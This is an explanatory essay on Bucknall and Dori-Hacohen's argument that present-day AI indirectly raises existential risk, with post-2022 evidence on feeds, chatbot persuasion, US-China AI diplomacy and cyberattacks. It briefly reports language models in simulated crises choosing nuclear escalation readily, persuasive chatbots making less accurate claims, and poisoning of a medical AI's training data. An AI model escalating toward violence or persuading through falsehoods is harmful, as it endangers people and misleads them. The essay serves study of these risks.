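# Current and Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor: Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's Argument

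## What do Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim, and what debate did they enter?

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk of a disaster from which humanity would never recover. Much of the writing on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns future systems that would match or exceed people at nearly everything. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued instead that AI systems already in use, or close to it, can indirectly raise the chance of such a disaster. These systems change the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, as well as how people get information. Such changes can make a nuclear war, a pandemic or a climate catastrophe more likely, or leave societies less able to cope with one.

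Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen illustrate the reasoning with a standard example from the earlier literature. A war between great powers need not end humanity, but it could push the states involved toward using nuclear or biological weapons, and it would give them reason to spend more on inventing new ones. Anything that makes such a war more likely therefore adds indirectly to the danger. They count AI among these causes because, if governments come to believe that they are racing each other for AI, tensions rise and the chance of armed conflict may rise too. Their causal diagram includes this chain and several others.

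Bucknall, of Uppsala University in Sweden, did the work as a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Dori-Hacohen is a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, in a laboratory that studies threats to the information ecosystem, meaning the platforms, media, algorithms and habits through which people receive and judge information. They first presented the thesis on a poster, *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor*, at SafeAI, an online workshop held on 28 February and 1 March 2022. In *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the organizers, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), asked participants to be critical but constructive, and two participants commented on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's work. The full paper followed at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford in August, and on the preprint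 server arXiv in September. Its title added "current", which widens the claim to systems that people were already using, and "potential", which softens it.

### The terms of the argument

Most of the vocabulary comes from two writers. The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the idea of existential risk, defining existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the event in which that destruction happens. The three kinds are extinction, a collapse of civilization from which nobody ever rebuilds, and a permanent dystopia, which Ord described as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord excluded a new dark age, however dreadful, if humanity would eventually recover from it.

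Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes dystopia, which matters for an argument about present-day AI. Under this definition, a regime that made itself permanent using face recognition, predictive policing and software that claims to read emotions from faces could amount to an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. If only extinction counted, these tools would bear on existential risk only if they somehow led to mass death. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reach the same conclusion about an Orwellian autocracy, provided that it both emerges and stabilizes. Elsewhere they describe the danger as a global and sustainable autocracy. This condition is demanding, since no dictatorship so far has been worldwide, let alone permanent. They hold that AI surveillance raises the possibility of such a regime, but they decline to say how probable it is.

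A risk source, in this vocabulary, is something that could itself bring about an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go through nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, climate change, natural hazards such as asteroids, and advanced AI with the wrong aims. A risk factor is a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers there count the burden of cancer and of heart disease, and they also ask a question that cuts across diseases: how much less ill health would there be if nobody smoked? The same subtraction works for existential risk. If X is an existential catastrophe within the century and F is the factor, the contribution of F is

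Pr(X) − Pr(X | F does not occur).

Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six and guessed that removing great-power war might reduce it by as much as a tenth, or more than one and a half percentage points. On those guesses, great-power war would contribute more risk than all natural hazards combined. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not make a similar estimate for AI. By definition, anything that increases existential risk is a risk factor, even if it adds only one chance in a billion.

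Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took their definition of "near-term AI" from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) applies the term to AI that already exists or that developers are actively building "with a clear path to being built and deployed". Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. This is close to what most writers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks. An AGI is "unaligned" if its aims conflict with human values.

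Baum defined near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, and acknowledged that this blurs the line between them. Today's targeting software might still be used in B-52 bombers in the 2050s and would remain near-term AI by this definition, while AGI might arrive within 25 years. Baum also defined the terms from the standpoint of 2019–2020 and expected their meanings to change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly used "near-term AI" to mean recommender systems, search engines, surveillance software and the language models of the day. If readers apply the term to later systems, it covers machines far more capable than those in the paper's examples.

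Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also broaden their thesis by treating an AI system as inseparable from its surroundings, including the companies that run it, the politics around it and the devices through which people use it. On this view, a social network's post-ranking algorithm should be considered together with the advertising business it serves. That seems reasonable, since the algorithm would not exist in its present form without the business. But this approach makes it harder to say how much of a social change was caused by AI rather than by the people who profit from it.

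### Two research communities

In 2022 these questions fell between two groups of researchers. One studied the present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and surveillance. Many of its members worked in the digital humanities or in the branch of computer science known as FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics). The other group studied existential risk, a field usually dated to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many of its members worried most about unaligned AI. Ord gave it a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, more than any other source. In March 2022 Joe Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy presented the basic case for such worries at Harvard, in a talk later posted as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*.

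The two groups had disagreed for years. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described one camp that wanted action now against superintelligent machines, even if such machines were centuries away, and another that dismissed the fear as premature. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "futurists" and "presentists". The best-known expression of the presentist view came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, recounted that some on the near-term side called long-term concerns a distraction from real problems, while some on the long-term side thought their own concerns were far more important than everyone else's. The dispute intensified after 2022.

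Others, including Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already tried to reconcile the two camps. Baum argued on practical grounds that the camps could cooperate while still disagreeing about what mattered most, because many of the same measures would serve both. Research that makes today's systems safer may also help with later ones, and regulators set up now may still be working when more powerful AI arrives. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the bolder claim that the harms that concern the near-term camp can themselves contribute to the catastrophes that concern the long-term camp. If they are right, a researcher on disinformation is already working on existential risk, whether or not the researcher thinks of it that way. The practical case for cooperation still stands if they are wrong or the effect is tiny.

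Prunkl and Whittlestone had meanwhile criticized the division between "near-term" and "long-term" AI research. They argued that the terms conflate four things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. In their view, people who sort all research into these two categories will tend to associate present-day AI with immediate, well-understood and mostly limited effects, and overlook its possible lasting ones. One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples was whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could cause irreversible inequality. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's thesis is about such neglected effects, because it links existing technology to effects that are extreme, uncertain and possibly permanent. They cite the criticism but keep Baum's labels because they consider the terms useful when precisely defined.

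### Structural risk and "boring apocalypses"

The thesis had close forerunners. In 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided harms into misuse, where someone uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misuses the system or the system that malfunctions. They proposed a third, structural perspective, in which a technology can do harm by changing the environment where people and states make decisions, even if it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

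Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation is that this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The example shows the kind of cause Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, because the trains ran properly and the generals used them for their ordinary purpose.

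Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example from AI concerns nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike, for instance on submarines. If AI made it much easier to find those submarines by sifting sensor data, the state that owns them might fear losing them and would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its intentions were purely defensive. A war could begin this way without any AI-controlled weapons being involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They concluded that where the structure creates the danger, restraining one reckless actor may barely reduce the risk, so remedies have to involve many actors at once.

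Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt this perspective, and several of their chains are structural, especially the arms race. Others are not, such as the possibility that someone might use AI to design a dangerous pathogen, which is misuse. A single effect of AI can be both a structural risk and a risk factor, because the first term describes how a harm comes about and the second describes how it affects the odds of catastrophe.

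The other forerunner came from law and policy. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complained that researchers on existential risk looked mainly for single, spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. Civilizations of the past, they pointed out, often declined slowly, through many interacting weaknesses. From disaster studies they took a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

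The hazard is the outside threat. Vulnerability is a weakness within society that makes it more likely to succumb, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake becomes a disaster only where buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone cannot withstand it. Liu and colleagues attach no numbers to the formula, but it shows how risk can grow while the hazard stays the same. The same virus is more dangerous to a population that distrusts its health authorities, and Liu and colleagues list ingrained distrust of government as an example of vulnerability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account of pandemics has the same form, with misinformation on social media undermining masking and vaccination.

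Liu and colleagues had already applied the idea to AI. They wrote that automated cyberattacks, computer-driven propaganda and unemployment through automation would not lead directly to catastrophe, but could damage international cooperation so much that humanity would cope worse with threats from other sources, such as synthetic biology and climate change. Their argument took only a few sentences, but it is very nearly the thesis of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 paper. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly added detail and order, by taking AI as their whole subject and tracing its effects on each source of risk in turn.

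### What they do not claim

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that some scenarios of danger from AGI are valid and deserve attention, but they object that less powerful systems had been missing from the discussion. They count unaligned AGI among the risk sources that present-day AI could aggravate, since companies or states in a race may cut corners on safety and still be doing so when someone builds an AGI.

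Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also do not claim that catastrophe is likely. Following Bostrom, they reason that losing humanity's whole future would be so great a loss that even a small reduction in its probability is extremely valuable, so a risk can deserve attention even if its estimated probability is low. This reasoning can justify looking into a risk, but deciding whether disinformation deserves more effort than, say, asteroid defense requires the magnitudes they leave open. They call their text a position paper and speak of "plausible pathways", though the abstract says that the exposition "demonstrates" the existence of causal pathways to existential risk. The more modest wording fits the contents better, because evidence supports many of the individual links, such as the spread of surveillance technology, while the step from there to a catastrophe rests on argument.

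Finally, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make no claim about whether AI does more harm than good. They write that AI could greatly help people devise and coordinate responses to existential risks, but they discuss the benefits only briefly because they did not aim to weigh them against the harms. This omission affects how one should read the title. Applying the definition of a risk factor strictly would mean comparing existential risk in the world as it is with the risk in a world without AI. That comparison would include every benefit of AI, such as better detection of cyberattacks. It would also include surveillance, which Liu and colleagues thought might stop someone from engineering a pandemic but might also serve a totalitarian government. AI as a whole could turn out to reduce existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defend the narrower hypothesis in their abstract, that certain documented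 effects of AI can act as risk factors, which could be true even if AI on balance makes humanity safer.

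## How does present-day AI lead to existential risk in their account?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument in a single causal diagram. It starts with current and near-term AI, which changes five areas: relations between states, between states and companies, and between states and citizens; cybersecurity; and social media with its recommender systems (the software that picks what each user sees). It ends with six existential risks: unaligned AGI, natural hazards, nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage and a stable repressive regime. The middle of the diagram shows two general risk factors, diverted resources and compromised political decision-making, which could weaken the response to any danger.

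### What AI changes

Among states, present-day AI adds to existential risk largely through perceptions of shifting power. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that America's technological lead was under threat, and China had published a national plan for AI in 2017. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see two ways in which a shift of power toward China could add to existential risk. First, people who expect a Chinese-led technological order to be more dystopian may count the shift itself as a danger, a view the two researchers call Euro- and US-centric. Second, regardless of which country would use AI better, alarm in the West about losing the lead can feed the sense of a race, which discourages cooperation and safety precautions and encourages investment in autonomous weapons.

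Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that the largest technology companies have become hard for states to govern. In February 2021, Australia proposed a law requiring platforms such as Facebook and Google to pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have made it the 54th wealthiest country by gross domestic product (GDP). That comparison overstates Alphabet's size, because GDP counts only the value a country adds, while revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers. The Australian dispute is better evidence of the companies' bargaining power, but that power came from their control over search and news feeds, which is only partly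 due to AI.

Surveillance shifts power from citizens to the state. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite, found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had generally understood, including democracies as well as autocracies. Laws and ethical rules have not kept up. Companies also take part. Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 US police departments, and its employees advised the police on how to persuade reluctant residents to share their footage. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ask how stable democracies will manage more powerful systems if they fail to meet their own standards for present ones.

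The rest of the argument concerns information. Search engines and social networks earn money from advertising, so their operators train the ranking software to hold people's attention. This software tends to promote material that provokes anger or other strong emotions, and to show people more of what they already like. The resulting polarization helps misinformation spread, and propagandists exploit it. During the 2016 US election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users into large groups, then gradually prepared them to accept disinformation. Synthetic media make the problem worse by making false stories convincing and by letting a guilty politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

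In cybersecurity, AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to tailor attacks to a target, and they can change how defenders' machine-learning systems behave by tampering with the training data. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen illustrate such tampering with a medical system, in which adding 8% faulty data changed the recommended drug doses by more than 75% for half the patients. Defenders can use AI to monitor networks and spot intruders in volumes of data that no human team could read. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call the balance disputed but find the arguments that attackers will have the advantage persuasive.

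### Where the seven links lead

The colours in the diagram mark seven kinds of causal link.

| Link | Starts from | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; diverted resources |
| Great power war | Relations between states | Nuclear risk; biological risk |
| Malicious use of AI | AI itself | Biological risk; social media |
| Carbon emissions from training AI | AI itself | Environmental risk |
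| AI surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Stable repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Compromised political decision-making |
| Changed collective behaviour | Social media | Compromised political decision-making; biological risk; environmental risk |

An arms race leads to unaligned AGI because competitors neglect safety, as described above. It also diverts resources because governments preoccupied with a rival have less money and attention for anything else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that a narrow focus on the pandemic was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

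If great powers' rivalry over AI turned military and one side struck first, the war could lead to nuclear catastrophe. The aftermath of the explosions could cool the climate, causing a nuclear winter and widespread famine. Rivalry could also push states to develop biological weapons, and few institutions exist to prevent this. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, citing Ord, write that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

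Malicious use is the shortest route from AI to biological risk. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call this possibility speculative but support it by pointing to AI's success in predicting how proteins fold. Malicious use also links AI to social media, where propagandists can use AI to target disinformation. An uncoloured arrow beside that link in their diagram represents unintended harm, such as filter bubbles, the feedback loops that keep showing people what they already agree with.

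Carbon emissions, surveillance and lobbying each have a single arrow. Training large models uses energy and so adds directly to climate change. Surveillance could help a repressive government identify its opponents and stay in power. Companies that gain influence over legislators by lobbying, or political quarrels over how to regulate those companies, could make it harder for governments to act on any serious threat.

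The changes in collective behaviour affect the widest range of risks, because averting many dangers requires millions of people to act together. A quarantine works only if most people follow it, and they are more likely to do so if they trust whoever ordered it. Climate policy needs some public agreement that the problem exists. A polarized electorate can also choose representatives who refuse to compromise, leaving parliaments unable to pass laws to reduce existential risks of any sort.

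Cybersecurity has no labelled link of its own. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hold that it matters to existential risk only through relations between states, for example when a country's access to its adversary's secrets makes a first strike more likely. A reviewer pointed out that cybersecurity also affects relations between states and citizens, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged that effect too small to include.

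Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe some routes in their text that their diagram omits. They write that companies may race each other to build AI, that such a race may already be under way, and that it could lead to the same neglect of safety, but the diagram's arms-race link starts only from relations between states. They also name nuclear war among the dangers that public action can make better or worse, but no link runs from social media to nuclear risk. These gaps are forgivable in a diagram presented only as a first step, but they are a problem for anyone who counts its arrows.

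### A worked example

The diagram shows which way the influence runs and leaves its strength open. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the strength. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1% if a great power war occurs and 0.1% if none does. Suppose also that the chance of such a war would be 20% without AI, and that AI raises it to 25%. Total risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

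Without AI: 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.28%

With AI: 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 0.325%

AI has added 0.045 percentage points, which makes the total about 16% higher than before. Now suppose that a war would be far less dangerous to humanity's long-term future, and that the chance of catastrophe after one is only 0.2%. AI has exactly the same effect on the chance of war, but total risk rises only from 0.12% to 0.125%. The addition is nine times smaller. In general,

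added risk = (rise in the chance of war) × (risk with war − risk without war).

A longer chain contains more such factors. For example, AI might cause the five-point rise in the chance of war by making an arms race more likely. If war is 35% likely with a race and 10% likely without one, and AI raises the chance of a race from 40% to 60%, the chance of war rises from 20% to 25%, as above. Uncertainty about any of these numbers makes the result uncertain too. Even if a study proved that AI has made governments more suspicious of each other, the added existential risk could still be almost zero.

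The last factor is the hardest to estimate because there are no past existential catastrophes to count, whereas great powers have fought about two wars a century over the past 500 years. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a great power war in the coming decades at between 10% and 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The top of the first range is five times the bottom, while the top of the second is forty times the bottom. Even allowing for the different periods, uncertainty about whether a war will happen can't explain the whole spread in the second range, and much of it comes from uncertainty about what a war would do.

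Past wars are only a limited guide to the risk of extinction. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to wars since 1816 and found that any given war had at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. At 50 wars a century, the risk is about 1.5% per century. A writer at 80,000 Hours thinks this is too high, because a war that killed everyone would have to be more than 100 times as large as the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. But the estimate could also be too low, because the data cover only battle deaths and include wars fought with cannons and horses.

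Estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons alone also differ. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that Ord puts the chance of nuclear war ending humanity within a century at about 1 in 1,000, while 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk of an existential catastrophe at around 1 in 10,000. Both figures are informed guesses. A tenfold disagreement about this last step in the causal chain would outweigh most of what researchers could hope to learn about how AI affects diplomacy.

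Part of the difficulty is that the last link contains several steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that each step in such a chain needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. They add that a disaster on the scale of civilization becomes existential only if the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what a viable human future requires. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace the nuclear link only as far as famine and possible extinction, and say little about why survivors would not recover.

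The calculation above also assumes that AI makes war more likely but no worse. The author at 80,000 Hours expects that AI might do both, for instance by speeding up fighting so much that people can't intervene. If AI raised the chance of catastrophe after a war from 1% to 1.2%, total risk in the first example would reach 0.375%, and AI's contribution would more than double. The link from war to catastrophe is therefore poorly known, and AI may also change it, which a fixed arrow cannot represent.

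### Counting arrows

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the diagram to tentatively rank the effects of AI. They suggest that an effect that acts through several kinds of link, or on several sources of risk, may contribute more to total risk than an effect with only one. They therefore judge relations between states particularly important for future research, since rivalry acts on "five of the six identified sources of risk". They are less concerned about relations between states and citizens, which lead only to a repressive regime. They call such deductions "speculative at best", since the result depends on the strength of each factor and the size of each risk.

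The count of five is hard to reproduce. The diagram shows six risks on the right, while a footnote lists only five sources, leaving out the repressive regime. Labelled links run directly from relations between states to three of the six: unaligned AGI, nuclear risk and biological risk. Natural and environmental risks would bring the total to five, since money spent on a race can't be used to find asteroids or cut emissions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen probably had this in mind, but they describe the general factors as affecting risk from any source, which would make the total six.

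Counting these indirect effects also undermines the ranking. Social media is directly linked to biological and environmental risk and reaches the other risks through compromised political decision-making, so it scores as well as rivalry between states. So do relations between states and companies, which also affect political decision-making. Rivalry still has more colours, because the arms race and great power war have one each. But the text describes an arms race turning military, so these are partly successive stages of one process. Drawing them as a single link would remove rivalry's advantage, though the risks themselves would be the same.

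The size of each effect matters more than any of this. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, and AlterNet reports that he puts the risks from climate change and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 each. On these numbers, making unaligned AI just 1% more dangerous, in relative terms, would add as much risk as doubling the danger from nuclear war, though each effect counts as one arrow.

Relations between states might still deserve first place for a different reason. They are the only one of the five areas with a direct link to unaligned AGI, which Ord considers by far the largest risk. But the ranking would then rest mainly on AGI, which would weaken the wider argument, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set out to show that AI already in use matters to existential risk apart from unaligned AGI.

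The low ranking of surveillance is harder to defend. A permanent worldwide tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, so a single arrow to that outcome could matter more than several arrows to dangers from which people might recover. Surveillance may still not be the greater threat, because making such a regime global and permanent would be difficult. Ranking surveillance requires an estimate of how likely that is, which can't be obtained by counting arrows.

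Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call for numerical estimates as a next step, though they expect these to be challenging and speculative. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a later method that traces chains from a feature of an AI system, through intermediate technical or social states, to the eventual harm, and includes points where risks amplify each other. Breaking a chain into smaller steps would at least let others inspect the guesses, but the final harm would still be hard to estimate because there are no past cases to learn from.

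### The missing benefits

Ord's counterpart to a risk factor is an existential security factor, which the EA Forum's entry *existential risk factor* defines as something that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. The diagram includes no security factors, although AI might help researchers develop vaccines or find dangerous asteroids. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they did not aim to assess AI's net effect.

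The answer is adequate for their main claim. Suppose that in the first invented example AI also helped doctors detect outbreaks early, which cut existential risk by 0.05 percentage points. AI would then make humanity slightly safer overall, because the arms race adds only 0.045 points through war. But that added risk would still be real, and humanity would be safer still with early detection and no arms race. Governments can often pursue a benefit of AI without accepting a harm, so it makes sense to study a harmful effect even when AI lowers the total risk.

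The answer works less well for the ranking, which compares how much different effects of AI contribute to total risk. If the rivalry that leads states toward biological weapons also leads them to invest in vaccines and disease monitoring, its contribution is the risk added by the weapons minus the risk removed by those investments, and that difference could be small.

The argument for a single link must sometimes account for AI's benefits as well as its harms. Software that predicts how proteins fold may help people develop both vaccines and pathogens. Whether AI strengthens or weakens cybersecurity depends on whether it helps defenders or attackers more. If it helped defenders more, states would have less to fear from each other's intrusions, which could reduce the tension between them.

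## What has evidence since 2022 shown about these links?

In each pathway in the diagram, AI changes society in some way, and that change makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Researchers can measure the first step, for example by altering what people see on social media and then asking how they feel about their political opponents, but they can rarely measure the second. Evidence can therefore do more to weaken a pathway than to confirm it, because the pathway fails if AI does not have the supposed effect on society. Nearly everything researchers have learned since 2022 concerns the first step.

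### Filter bubbles and hostile posts

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim that social media feeds enclose people in filter bubbles and that these feeds promote anger and hostility. Later experiments give little support to the first claim and more to the second.

The largest test of filter bubbles took place on Facebook during the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed. The researchers also cut the like-minded share from about 54% to 36% for some of the 23,377 volunteers over three months. They found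 no measurable change on eight measures, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

This result counts against filter bubbles as a cause of polarization, but it doesn't rule out that years of using Facebook had already affected the volunteers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a reason to take that possibility seriously. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, and made people 7.4 percentage points less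 likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped.

An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss its influence. But Gauthier and colleagues also found that neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the opposing party. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument depends on people becoming unable to cooperate, which is different from opinion shifting in one direction.

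The best evidence that feeds can affect hostility comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. They built a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term U.S. trend in these feelings. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to four degrees.

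Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts, but not whether X's own ranking promotes them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) addresses that question by comparing X's ranked feed with its chronological one. The ranked feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content. The ranking did not simply match users' politics, since left-leaning users saw over 22% more right-leaning content than in their chronological feed. Right-leaning users saw 17% less left-leaning content.

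These findings don't fully agree. If the ranking promotes hostile posts, and hostile posts make people more hostile, then switching the ranking on should have increased polarization in 2023. The participants may explain part of the difference, since Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained a minimum of political content, shortly before a presidential election. X may also have changed in the meantime. The effect on hostility seems real under some conditions, but small. All four studies tested only the first half of the pathway, not whether people who feel two degrees colder toward their opponents are less likely to obey a quarantine or support a climate treaty.

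### Chatbots that persuade

When Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote, propagandists could use AI mainly to target messages and to fake recordings. They can now also use chatbots to persuade people directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. For one of the models, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

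Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so the personalized propaganda that many people feared has little advantage over a good general argument. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This supports the worry about misinformation, because someone who trains or instructs a chatbot only to persuade may spread falsehoods unintentionally.

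In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and stood to win up to £1,000, yet AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. After practicing against the AI, the debaters could match it only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. This makes the method cheap to expand, because a campaign can hold more conversations by adding computing power instead of trained staff.

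In experiments about actual elections, short chats with AI also moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effect would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). A propagandist must first get people to talk to the chatbot, and those people can also hear warnings about it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that telling participants the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive.

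The chatbot in that experiment also put this ability to better use, by arguing against common misconceptions about economics. A health authority could use the same ability to answer doubts about a vaccine. The evidence shows that AI can change political opinions, but whether this makes a society better or worse at handling a crisis depends on who uses it and for what.

### Rivalry, war and misuse

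The AI rivalry between the United States and China continues, now alongside some diplomacy. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

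The agreement lacks detail. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described warm talks that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two leaders also disagree about rules for AI in general, with Trump opposing global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

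This partly supports the claim that a race discourages cooperation, since the governments still restrict each other's access to technology. But the race has not prevented cooperation, and the governments have a new subject to discuss because they share a worry about AI. This evidence concerns the first half of the pathway, and even there nobody can tell from a summit how much the chance of a great power war has changed.

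A study of simulated crises comes closer to the second half. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in seven scenarios. They could choose from 30 options, ranging from withdrawing troops to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centers. The models crossed the nuclear threshold readily, although they rarely chose all-out nuclear war, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. These results are a reason to keep language models away from decisions about nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence about whether a war is likely, because a model in a game doesn't face the losses that real leaders would. They also concern a danger that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hardly discussed, since in their account people still decide whether to fight.

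Their claim that cybersecurity matters to existential risk only through relations between states has held up less well. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. They can do this without a government's support. If criminals shut down hospitals or power stations during a pandemic, they weaken the response to it even if no two states become more hostile. The diagram should therefore have a second route from cybersecurity, through society's ability to respond. It is unclear how much that route matters. The Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice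 would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

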